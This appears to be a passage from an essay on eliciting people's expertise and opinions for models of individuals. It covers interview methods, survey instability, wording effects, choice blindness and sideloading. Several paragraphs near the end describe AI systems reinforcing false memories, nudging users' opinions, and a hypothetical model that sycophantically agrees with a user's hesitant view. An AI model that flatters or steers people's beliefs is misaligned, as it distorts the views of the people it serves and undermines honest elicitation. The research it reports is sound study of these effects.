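In *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, Hoffman sorts the methods for eliciting such knowledge into three groups: analysing the tasks that experts usually perform, interviewing them, and setting contrived tasks that reveal their reasoning without necessarily asking about it. In a think-aloud protocol, the expert says what they are thinking while doing a task, as the users of MyScholarQA did. This records thoughts the expert might not remember later, but talking can interfere with urgent work. In *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer (2019) suggest that doctors and nurses who resuscitate newborn babies should think aloud only in simulations. After a real emergency, they could watch video from the eye-tracking glasses they wore to help them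 recall what they were thinking.

The critical decision method avoids the problem by asking people about a past event. It is the more common choice in medicine. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, found 36 studies that used it and four that used think-aloud exercises.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used it with 19 nurses from the intensive care units for newborns at three hospitals. The subject was necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. It kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it, and early detection is critical. But the early signs are subtle, and most babies in intensive care will show some of them at some point without having the disease. Each interview lasted one and a half to two hours and went as follows:

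1. The nurse recalled a case in which they suspected the disease and were right.
2. The nurse and the interviewer drew up a timeline of what happened.
3. The interviewer went back along the timeline and asked what the nurse had noticed, suspected and judged at each point.
4. They discussed a case in which the nurse had suspected the disease wrongly, and one in which the nurse had missed the early signs or blamed something else.

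The nursing textbooks listed the common signs, but they often didn't separate early signs from late ones, and they contained little about the baby's condition outside the abdomen. The nurses' accounts added the order in which signs appear and some thresholds for acting on them. An experienced nurse who saw one or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling abdomen, started watching for more. If two or more appeared together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or more frequent pauses in breathing, the nurse usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that they could stop the baby's feeds. A late sign, such as a discoloured abdomen, meant that the baby needed attention at once. Experienced nurses also checked each baby's chart for a harmless explanation for the signs.

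Militello found few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five less experienced ones, perhaps because two years in nursing is enough to learn these strategies. The study didn't test whether teaching the strategies helps anyone detect the disease earlier. The nurses also knew by the time of the interview how each case had ended, which may have made their reasoning seem more orderly than it was on the ward.

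Zehnder and colleagues describe a similar study, by Crandall and others, of how nurses recognise the early stages of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Of the cues the nurses used to diagnose it correctly, 36% appeared in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. One was what nurses called "sick eyes". Training materials and textbooks later included the new cues, so knowledge first obtained by questioning people can later become available in writing.

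A general request to explain a procedure usually gets an incomplete answer. According to Zehnder and colleagues, medical experts who describe a procedure to beginners leave out about 70% of the decisions it requires, probably because they make most of them without conscious thought. Structured prompts led surgeons to describe 22% more steps on average. *BC Protocol* (2026) adapts these interview methods to produce written examples of expert reasoning for training language models, which can use ordinary explanations and don't need if-then rules.

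### Asking for a probability

A columnist who writes "the carbon tax will cut emissions" might be 60% sure or 95% sure. Prose rarely shows which, but an interviewer can ask for a number. The National Research Council's *Eliciting Expert Judgment* (1983) treated getting judgements from experts as a problem that many projects shared but nobody was responsible for. It aimed to study the problem as a whole so that each system designer wouldn't have to start from scratch.

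One standard technique uses imaginary bets. The interviewer offers the columnist a choice between £100 if emissions from home heating fall by a fifth within ten years and £100 if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red. If 70 of the balls are red and the columnist prefers the bag, their probability for the fall in emissions is below 70%. The interviewer then changes the number of red balls until the columnist has no preference. If this happens at 60, the columnist's probability is 60%. For a quantity such as the size of the fall, the interviewer can ask for a middle figure that the true value is equally likely to be above or below, then a low figure that it has a 5% chance of falling below and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The gap between the low and high figures shows how uncertain the columnist is.

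The interviewer can also reward honesty by applying the Brier score to the forecast, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the columnist's real probability is p and they state q, the penalty they should expect is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on what they say, so they minimize their expected penalty by setting q equal to p. A newspaper may reward a columnist for sounding certain, but under this score a columnist who is 60% sure expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.33 for saying 90%.

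These numbers could help a model predict belief updates. Suppose a new study's result is three times as likely if the tax doesn't cut emissions as if it does. A columnist who was 60% sure that the tax cuts emissions should fall to 33% and so change sides, while one who was 95% sure should fall only to 86%, even though their earlier columns might have been identical. But no experiment described so far has tested whether giving a model such numbers improves its predictions. Some of the numbers may also mean very little, because a columnist who has never thought about the odds might say 70% just because it sounds suitably confident.

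### What more writing could have supplied

People can write down almost anything they can tell an interviewer. The useful comparison is therefore between interviews and what people actually write, including how much more of that writing a model would need to learn the same things.

More columns would often reveal the reasons behind a conclusion, because columnists regularly state them. A longer archive is also more likely to include a column about a policy that is fair but inefficient, where the columnist has to choose between fairness and efficiency. If no such policy has come up, an interviewer can invent one and ask about it. The columnist's reply is still only evidence, because people make mistakes about their own reasons.

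People write about their exceptions only when something prompts them to. Suppose the columnist opposes bans in general but makes an exception for one topic in fifty. If topics came up at random, forty columns would have a 45% chance of missing the exception, and 200 columns would have about a 2% chance. In practice, editors and news events determine many of the topics, so even 200 columns might miss it. Interviewers using the critical decision method look for exceptions deliberately by asking for cases in which the expert's judgement was wrong.

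As with the patient's limit on risk, a record can reveal a threshold if it includes cases just above and just below it. Hospital charts probably show when nurses called a doctor, so enough of them might have given Militello some of the same thresholds without any interviews. The charts would be less likely to include signs that a nurse noticed and dismissed. Opinion columns are a worse source of thresholds, because writers tend to pick clear cases to make their point. Columns are also a poor source on trade-offs, since a writer can praise both lower bills and lower emissions for years without saying how much of one they would give up for the other.

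More writing of the same kind would add little evidence of how confident a person is in their beliefs. If a columnist leaves their doubts out of their columns, reading 400 columns won't reveal them. Private emails might contain more hedging. A few people also publish forecasts with probabilities, which can be better evidence than an interview because they were made before the outcome was known.

Writing also doesn't reliably show what a person doesn't know, because a columnist who has never mentioned heat pumps may have had no reason to. Asking helps, but how the question is phrased matters. *Modeling Expertise* cites research in which students studied worked physics examples, and the weaker problem solvers almost always thought they had understood them. An interviewer would learn more by asking the columnist how a heat pump works than by asking whether they know.

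An archive also keeps views that its author has since abandoned, often without announcing the change in print. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, asked 316 scientists whether they had lost confidence in any of their own published findings. 44% said they had, and another 14% weren't sure. Those who said yes were asked about the case for which they felt most responsible, and their loss of confidence was on the public record in only 17% of these cases. So more than a third of the scientists had lost confidence in a finding that a reader of their work would probably assume they still believed.

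Respondents most often stayed silent because they didn't feel sure enough to say anything publicly (68%). Some thought it unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention (46%), and some worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings (33%). The respondents weren't a representative sample, and scientists with doubts may have been more willing to take part. The project also collected 13 signed statements, which show how completely scientists can change their minds. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, for example, described most of the conclusions of his 2005 paper as "absurd on their face". A model could learn about such a change only if the author published a later statement and the builder included it, or if somebody asked the author.

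In the signed statements, researchers also disclosed things they had kept out of the original papers, such as a measure omitted because it complicated their story. Their private emails or lab notes might have contained the same facts. Questioning generally has no clear advantage over writing for learning secrets, since people put things in diaries and messages that they would refuse to tell an interviewer. The survey by Rohrer and colleagues was anonymous, and scientists might answer differently if their replies went into a model that colleagues could question.

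That leaves views on topics the person has never written about. If the columnist already has a view on boiler bans, it may be in an email or a conversation that the model's builder hasn't seen, and a larger record could include it. If they have never considered the question, no record can contain their view, because they don't have one yet. A model may still correctly predict what they would say, but only asking them will produce the view. Nor can we tell from an old column whether its author still agrees with it. No earlier text could have supplied Dennett's afterthought about robots and belief, for example, because he gave it only after seeing how people had read his answer.

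### Skill that people can't put into words

Questions work less well for tacit knowledge, which people can use in judgement or action but don't normally put into words. *Modeling Expertise* points out that a tennis teacher may describe their own serve less accurately than somebody watching it. The chapter also discusses Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who solved problems aloud in front of students. To find a pattern in the solutions to some equations, he tried simpler equations first, a strategy students could easily copy. But he rejected one set of solutions after remarking that he saw nothing in it that would generalize, and he didn't explain how he could tell. A columnist may likewise be unable to say why a particular argument for the boiler ban seems slightly dishonest to them.

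Examples of what experts do can help explain how they think. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to work out how expert maths tutors respond to children's mistakes. An earlier team had interviewed four experts and summarised their approach in three steps. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 conversations, each with a beginner's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to describe how the experts think. They then gave people who had never tutored maths one of the two sets of guidance, and GPT-4o scored the novices' replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and care.

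| Guidance that the beginners received | Average gap below the experts' score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's own advice, without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's advice from the conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's advice from the conversations, in any number of steps | −0.09 |

The longer advice from the conversations worked best, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o understood the experts better than they understood themselves. When limited to three steps, GPT-4o's advice was no better than the interview version, so the interviews may have lost some of their value when the earlier team condensed them. The longer advice was clearly better than the interview version only for care. It included instructions to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the interview version listed encouragement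 as one of many options. GPT-4o's scores may also partly reflect a bias toward a certain manner, since in a separate test it rated replies it had written with this advice above the experts' own. Still, the result suggests that a builder should collect examples of a person's decisions as well as ask them to explain themselves.

### Sideloading

Some enthusiasts have tried to combine a large written record with repeated correction by the person. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) takes its name from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a father adjusts a computer model of himself until he can't tell it from the original. In the paper's method, the person writes a very long prompt for a language model, tests the result and changes the prompt wherever the answers seem wrong. They add facts to correct factual errors, and rules or samples of their conversation to correct errors of character.

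Alexey Turchin made such a model of himself. He had diaries covering fifteen years, but he also wrote a separate file of facts, starting with those that best predict his behaviour. His mother tongue, for example, belongs much nearer the top than the name of his literature teacher. The model sometimes portrayed him as more aggressive and vulgar than he is, and invented memories to match. He thinks stereotypes about men of his age and nationality overrode the facts in the file. Turchin could reject the invented memories at once, but a stranger might have believed them.

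After about a month of work, he estimated that the model got 70% of facts right, captured 20% of his manner and produced almost no original insights. These figures are his impressions of his own project, without a baseline or held-out questions. He admits that he knew what sort of questions to expect and had already written the answers into the prompt. The project's website, *OpenSideloading*, defines its test of facts as accuracy on information in the file, so the test measures whether the model can find what it was given. The site also proposes testing whether a model predicts a person's future choices, which would be much more informative, but reports no results.

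Repeatedly correcting the model can also mislead the person doing it. Turchin and Sitelew warn that judging whether one answer after another "is me" quickly becomes tiring, and that the person may start to learn from the chatbot. If Turchin gradually picked up the model's opinions or turns of phrase, he would approve more of its answers even if it had not improved. A builder could check for this by recording the person's answers to a set of questions before they see the model.

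A dead person can't correct a model of themselves. In January 2026 a sideloading researcher began to build a model of Igor Kiriluk, a Russian scientist and transhumanist who had died suddenly in September 2022. The researcher had 2,000 pages of Kiriluk's private communications and 1,300 pages of his scientific publications. Kiriluk's mother added memories, recordings and photographs, which brought the total to about 4,000 pages. Kiriluk had never kept a diary. The system runs several language models together and saves its conversations, and somebody has to fix its errors every day.

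Kiriluk's closest friend thought the model conveyed his style, slang and interests very accurately. Other people reacted badly, mostly because of their religious beliefs or their views about consciousness. Neither reaction shows whether Kiriluk would have held the model's opinions. The friend was judging resemblance, as the experts on Dennett did, but had no new answers from Kiriluk for comparison. The model also kept returning to his unfinished doctorate, which might reflect how much the doctorate mattered to him, or only how the system handles its memory.

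Early versions also kept producing plans to finish an article after someone had told the system it was already published. The builder fixed this by adding a file of updates that overrides the older material and gives extra weight to six trusted people. This works for a publication date, which anyone can look up. But if one of the six corrects the model's answer to a political question that arose after 2022, the system will store that person's guess as Kiriluk's opinion, and he can't tell them whether they guessed right.

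## How questioning can change or create the answer

Unlike Kiriluk, a living columnist can say whether a model has their view right. But when they tell an interviewer that they oppose the boiler ban, they may have already held that opinion or formed it because somebody asked. Survey researchers have studied the difference since the 1940s, mostly by asking people the same question twice or in slightly different words.

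### Answers that change

A panel of American voters answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the political scientist Philip Converse's interpretation of the results. People's answers in one interview only weakly predicted their answers in the next, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. Converse doubted that they were changing their minds, because the overall balance of opinion barely moved and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. Real changes of mind should build up over time, so the answers four years apart should have matched less well.

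Converse proposed that the public contains two groups, people with firm opinions that never change and people with no opinion who answer more or less at random to be polite or to hide their ignorance. The second group's answers are non-attitudes. If Converse was right, everybody who changed sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their second answers should not help predict their third. This held almost exactly for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and roughly for the other questions.

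A different explanation fits such results equally well. Suppose opinion is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, and 23% of people change their answer between any two interviews. Under Converse's explanation, 54% could have fixed opinions while the other 46% answer at random, so that half of this second group changes each time. Under the other explanation, everybody has a real opinion but sometimes misreads the question or slips, and so gives that opinion only 87% of the time. In both cases, half of the people who changed sides between the first two interviews will change back at the third. The two explanations predict the same frequency for every possible sequence of three answers. Their predictions first differ at a fourth interview, when 60% of people would have given the same answer every time under Converse's explanation and 57% under the other.

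Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson reanalysed the same interviews and argued for the second kind of explanation, that most people have stable opinions which the questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, sum up the dispute as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions".

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, supported Achen's side by averaging people's answers to many questions about one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average. If answers to a single question correlate at 0.4 between interviews, and ten such questions measure the same opinion with independent errors, the averages should correlate at 10 × 0.4 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or 0.87. In their data, the averages became steadily more stable as questions were added, until they were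 almost as stable as party loyalty.

An average over ten questions measures a general leaning, which can be stable even when opinions on particular policies are not. A columnist could be suspicious of government intervention for decades and still have no settled opinion of a boiler ban. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) concluded that most of the instability lies in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. However, *Static stability and evolving constraint*, which used panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, found a surprising degree of stability in all three periods. *Measuring Misperceptions* (Graham, 2022) found that even people who said they were 100% certain of a falsehood about climate change or vaccines often answered differently later.

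In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) reject both traditional explanations. In most of their surveys, people chose between two options described by lists of features, made several similar choices, and then were given the first choice again. Only moments had passed, so nothing relevant could have changed. In an earlier study with the same design, none of the 9,472 participants mentioned seeing a repeated question. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. Jenke and King also compared old and improved versions of four standard election-survey questions and found no significant difference in how often people changed their answers.

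Their own explanation is that human decisions are partly random. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate* (2026) describes an experiment in which they told people that one candidate had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice, then had them choose four times. The best strategy is to pick that candidate every time, but 45% of people didn't. People given two seconds to answer changed their answers almost half the time, compared with 26% of the time for people given six seconds. People who were very preoccupied before the survey were 13 percentage points more likely to be inconsistent than those who weren't.

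The 23% probably overstates how much a columnist would waver on a subject they write about. People have no earlier opinion of two invented candidates, and when each has a mix of good and bad features, the choice can easily be a near tie. Digital twins leave out much of this randomness, though. When Jenke and King had Claude answer as 1,500 simulated people who matched their human sample, its answers changed much less often than the humans' did. The same was true of the twins in the 1,052-person study.

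### Opinions about unknown laws

Some people will give an opinion on something they can't have considered. Smith describes a survey in the Cincinnati area in which a third of people took sides on a law that didn't exist. In a national survey by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, between 26% and 31% gave opinions on two real but extremely obscure bills.

These answers weren't random, contrary to what Converse's theory would suggest. One of the obscure bills was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many people supported it because they assumed from its name that it would curb inflation. They had a real attitude to inflation and applied it to a bill they had misunderstood. A columnist asked about an invented "Home Heating Standards Act" might similarly oppose it because it sounds like more regulation. A twin given the columnist's general outlook could predict this answer,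 perhaps every time, even though the columnist had no opinion of the act until the interviewer mentioned it.

Many people who would otherwise choose an answer say "don't know" when a question offers that option. In the 1978 General Social Survey, respondents were asked to place themselves between liberal and conservative. When the question didn't mention "don't know", 4.7% gave that answer, compared with 22.4% when it did. Schuman and Presser typically found that offering the option increased "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points.

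"Don't know" can mean several things, however. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers recorded whether each person who said it had no opinion or couldn't decide between the options, and 45% of them couldn't decide. People may also say it to keep their views private, to finish sooner, or to avoid the embarrassment of admitting an unpopular opinion. A model that treats all of these people as having no view will be wrong about many of them.

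A person who doesn't know the facts about a policy may still have a real opinion on it. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes a higher minimum wage without knowing what the current one is. Similarly, a columnist could oppose the boiler ban on principle without knowing when it would start.

### Wording and order

In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 75% of Americans would "not allow" speeches against democracy, but only 54% would "forbid" them, according to CBS News. The two answers have the same practical effect, but about one person in five seems to have been willing to give only the first, presumably because "forbid" sounds harsher. "Should the government ban new gas boilers?" and "Should the government stop allowing new gas boilers?" might also get different answers.

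Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization*, report that other researchers have since repeated Rugg's experiment with 36 samples in ten countries and found the same effect. Silber and colleagues themselves repeated a subtler experiment, in which Schuman and Presser asked Americans in 1974 whether someone who opposed all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak" in their community. In the 1974 experiment, 65.8% said yes, compared with 71.7% when the wording was "allowed the freedom to speak".

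Silber and colleagues tried both versions on 23,370 people in 11 countries. The added words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. The researchers think the word "freedom" sways people only in countries whose culture gives it special importance. That is plausible, but 11 countries is a small sample for testing a theory about national culture, and some of the evidence for what each country values comes from the lyrics of its national anthem.

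The order of questions can have a much larger effect. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist news reporters, but 73% said so when they had first been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. People seem to have felt obliged to grant the other side a right they had just claimed for their own. When researchers repeated the experiment with 36 modern samples, the combined effect was clear, but only 36% of the samples showed a significant effect in the expected direction. Many were probably too small to detect it on their own. The repeats also replaced communist countries with North Korea or another country, which may have changed how obliged people felt.

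An order effect can occur even when the opinion is firm. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* points out that what somebody wants on one issue can depend on what happens with another, and reports two survey experiments that support this explanation of order effects. A columnist might favour the boiler ban if the government pays for heat pumps and oppose it otherwise. If the interviewer has just asked about heat-pump grants, the columnist will probably answer with grants in mind, and might answer differently if the ban comes up first. Both answers would be accurate, but they would leave out the condition that the government pays.

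### Whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey to test their theory that people answer from a sample of competing reasons. The survey asked 457 people about government jobs, public services and aid to black Americans, and asked 360 of them again a month later. Half the participants answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half had to discuss the main ideas in each question before answering it.

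Depending on the question, between 36% and 48% of people who explained their answers afterwards showed some sign of conflicting views, compared with about 75% of those who stopped to think before answering. In May, one teacher passionately favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had become too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher may have believed both things throughout and thought of a different one each time.

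On this account, researchers create a mismatch when they build a twin from a long interview and test it on quick survey questions. Ten minutes of talk about boilers might bring out five reasons on each side, but a survey answer given in four seconds may depend on only one. The interview could therefore describe the columnist's opinion better and still predict the survey answer worse.

Some of the ambivalence may come from the method. Zaller and Feldman acknowledged in their 1987 paper that interviewers who press people to think critically can be accused of creating conflicts that weren't there before. Discussion may also make people's answers more stable. Answers changed less than usual in this study, which Zaller and Feldman attributed to the short gap between interviews and the requirement to discuss the issues. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the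 Mass Survey Response*, then tested whether spelling out the arguments in a question makes answers more stable, and found only modest support.

Jenke and King tested Zaller and Feldman's theory by asking people the same question twice, with the same priming material before it each time. If people waver because different things have just come to mind, this should have made their answers more consistent, but it made almost no difference. The result is evidence against recent questions being the main cause of wavering. It doesn't rule out the rest of the theory, because Zaller and Feldman also assume that chance affects which reasons people recall. Some of what Jenke and King call randomness in human decisions might be this chance in recall.

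### Preferences that depend on how you ask

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a related problem with choices between bets. They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payout. One had a high chance of a small prize, such as a 35 in 36 chance of $4, and the other had a low chance of a larger prize, such as an 11 in 36 chance of $16. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

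If these people had already known how much they liked each bet, they would have favoured the same one both times. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people asked for a price start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards, usually by too little, while a choice draws their attention to the odds. Slovic later described such preferences as constructed during the task. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to show that the effect came from careless experiments, but it persisted when they paid people according to their answers. In later experiments, reversals became much rarer when people repeatedly lost money because of them, so experience can teach people a consistent preference.

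Few people get that kind of feedback on their political opinions. A columnist could choose cheaper heating over faster emission cuts when an interviewer asks them to pick one, and then name a surprisingly high household cost that they would accept for the faster cuts. A twin built from the choice would predict that cost badly. The builder could put both answers in the prompt, each with the question that produced it, which would at least stop the model from treating either one as the columnist's exact valuation.

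### Reasons people get wrong

In the 1987 survey, people's answers had a correlation of about 0.7 with the reasons they gave just after answering, and about 0.4 with the reasons they gave just before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to errors in recording the answers. People may also have picked reasons that justified the answer they had just given.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone said no.

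Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their judgement, so they offer a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. If so, a person's explanations contain less information about that person than they appear to. This might be partly why explanations invented by a model helped more than a third as much as real ones in the PRIMEX experiment.

The stocking experiment doesn't rule out useful explanations in other cases. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so the only true thing they could say was that they couldn't tell the pairs apart. A columnist who has argued for a carbon tax for years has real arguments to report. Critics also pointed out that a shopper makes one choice and can't see a pattern that only appears across 52 people. People are also more reliable about what they were just thinking than about why they thought it, which is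 why Zaller and Feldman asked what had gone through people's minds.

### Answers people never gave

People can fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches. Many explained their "choice" by features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

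Because preferences about faces are trivial, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people a questionnaire, secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after they had answered, and asked them to read out and defend their answers. At least one reversed answer was accepted by 69% of participants, and 53% argued clearly at least once for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

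In a later experiment with 140 people, Strandberg and colleagues found that the effect can last. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers on political issues. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for those answers.

This is a serious problem for methods that show people a model's account of them and invite corrections. Suppose an assistant tells the columnist, "You oppose the boiler ban because it limits choice. Could you say more about that?" If the columnist had no firm view, they may accept the summary, supply an argument and come to believe it. The summary would then pass a later test of its accuracy. This may be more likely when people believe they are looking at their own answers, as they did in the experiments, and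 a summary clearly labelled as a guess might have less influence. But participants in Strandberg's experiment corrected half of the altered answers, so a person's objection to a summary is better evidence than their agreement with it.

### Who is asking

People also knowingly give false answers. Smith reviews studies that checked survey answers against official records. The studies found that people claim to have voted, or to hold a library card, more often than the records show, and admit to bankruptcy and drunk driving less often. Someone who gives a false answer will probably give the same one if asked again two weeks later.

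Privacy makes people more candid. In a 1995 survey of 1,690 American boys and young men, researchers randomly assigned some to a paper questionnaire and others to a computer that played the questions through headphones. Those who used the computer were at least three times as likely to report sex with another male or injecting drugs. The researchers could not check the answers against records, so they assumed, reasonably, that few teenagers would invent such things.

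An automated interviewer may have a similar advantage over a human one. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Participants who believed a computer controlled it reported being less afraid to disclose things and trying less to manage the impression they made than those who believed a person did. Observers also rated them as more open. However, the benefit depended on believing that nobody was watching. An employee whose answers will be used in a digital twin that colleagues can question has good reason to be guarded, even with a friendly interviewer.

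An AI interviewer's follow-ups can also introduce ideas that the person didn't have before. In a 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan and colleagues, 200 people watched a video of a robbery and then answered questions about it, some of them misleading. A language-model chatbot that confirmed wrong answers and elaborated on them produced 1.7 times as many false memories as a written questionnaire with the same misleading questions. The experimenters designed the chatbot to do this, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary AI interviewers mislead people. But a model that tends to agree with its users could easily reply "That makes sense, a ban does feel heavy-handed" after the columnist's first hesitant remark.

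Writing with an AI assistant can also change a person's opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The texts these people wrote leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

### Training people to fit the model

Researchers sometimes influence answers on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an AI system learns what to aim for from people's choices between pairs of its outputs. The learning algorithm depends on an assumption about how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers could influence people to choose in the way the algorithm assumes, instead of revising the assumption.

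Participants watched pairs of short clips of a delivery vehicle and said which path was better. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination. One assumption is that people prefer the clip in which the vehicle scores more points, and another is that they prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by how far each decision falls short of the best possible play. These assumptions can conflict, as when one vehicle picks up a coin while the other heads straight for the destination.

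The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one assumption or the other:

- They displayed the relevant score beside each clip without telling people to use it. Choices moved significantly towards whichever score they displayed.
- They taught people to calculate one of the scores. This also worked for both, but when people then judged a different game, only those taught to count points still chose differently from untrained people. The researchers suspect that the other calculation was too tiring.
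- They changed only the wording of the question. This shifted choices significantly for some of the assumptions in some settings.

Displaying the scores also made the algorithm more likely to learn a goal that led to nearly perfect play. Training people helped when the algorithm assumed that people judge decisions, but the algorithm did comparatively poorly with people trained to count points.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed their goals but not the goals themselves. They can say this because they had taught everyone the scoring rules, so they knew the right goal. Nobody has that knowledge about a columnist's politics. If an interviewer shows the cost per tonne of carbon beside every policy, the columnist's choices will probably follow cost more closely, and a model built on the assumption that the columnist cares about efficiency will fit those choices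 better, but only because of the display. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite work in which people override their own judgement when they know their choices will train an AI, because they want it to learn a particular norm. People who know they are building their own twin might likewise answer as the person they would like to be.

### What an answer is evidence of

High retest agreement shows that people answer consistently, but consistent answers can be inaccurate. Someone who always claims to have voted, whether or not they did, will match their earlier answer, as will someone who misreads the Monetary Control Act the same way twice. Accurate answers can also differ between tests if people's circumstances have changed or they are torn. A twin that reaches the retest level of agreement has therefore matched what people tell researchers, which may differ from what they think, what they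 would tell a friend or what they would do.

The columnist wrote the columns to persuade readers and probably formed some of the opinions while writing, so the columns aren't a purer source than an interview. An archive does have the advantage that the builder's questions can't have shaped it, because its author wrote it before the model's builder was involved.

Whether it matters that an interview created an opinion depends on how the opinion will be used. A historian or pollster who wants to know what the columnist thought on Monday has failed if the columnist formed that opinion during Tuesday's interview. An assistant that has to answer a government consultation on Wednesday may do better to use the new opinion, especially if the columnist formed it after hearing good arguments on both sides. Christiano's proposal to use people's considered judgements depends on questioning of this kind.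 But a considered view can look the same in a transcript as one planted by a leading question, so the builder needs to know how the columnist reached the view.

### Safeguards

The simplest check is to ask the important questions twice, with enough other questions in between that the person doesn't just repeat themselves. Jenke and King recommend this, according to PPC Land. Matching answers don't prove that the person has a real opinion, though. With the earlier figures, if Converse's account is right, 30% of the people who give the same answer twice are answering at random, and so are 10% of those who give it four times. If everybody has a real opinion and sometimes gives the wrong answer by mistake, two matching answers are right about 98% of the time.

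Asking a question again in the same words can't show whether the wording affected the answer, so at least one repeat should use different wording. An interviewer could ask the columnist whether the government should ban new gas boilers and, much later, whether households should be free to install them. If the columnist says yes to both, the twin should record both answers with their wording rather than average them into mild support. With many people, a builder can randomise the order of questions and measure how much the order affects the answers. One person can hear the questions for the first time in only one order, so it is safer to start with open questions and record the answers before showing the person the model's guesses.

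Every question should also make it easy to answer "I have no opinion" or, as a separate option, "I'm torn". The interviewer can then ask what the person knows about the subject and whether they had thought about it before. If a columnist says "not until now, but I suppose I'm against it", a twin can use the answer as long as it keeps the "not until now".

Finally, a builder can compare answers with what people do. Records of votes, purchases and donations can expose flattering answers that repeating the question would never catch. For the boiler ban, it might help to know whether the columnist signed a petition against it or replaced their boiler with a heat pump. Conduct needs interpreting too. Someone who strongly supports the ban may still buy a gas boiler if their old one breaks in January and the plumber has nothing else in stock.
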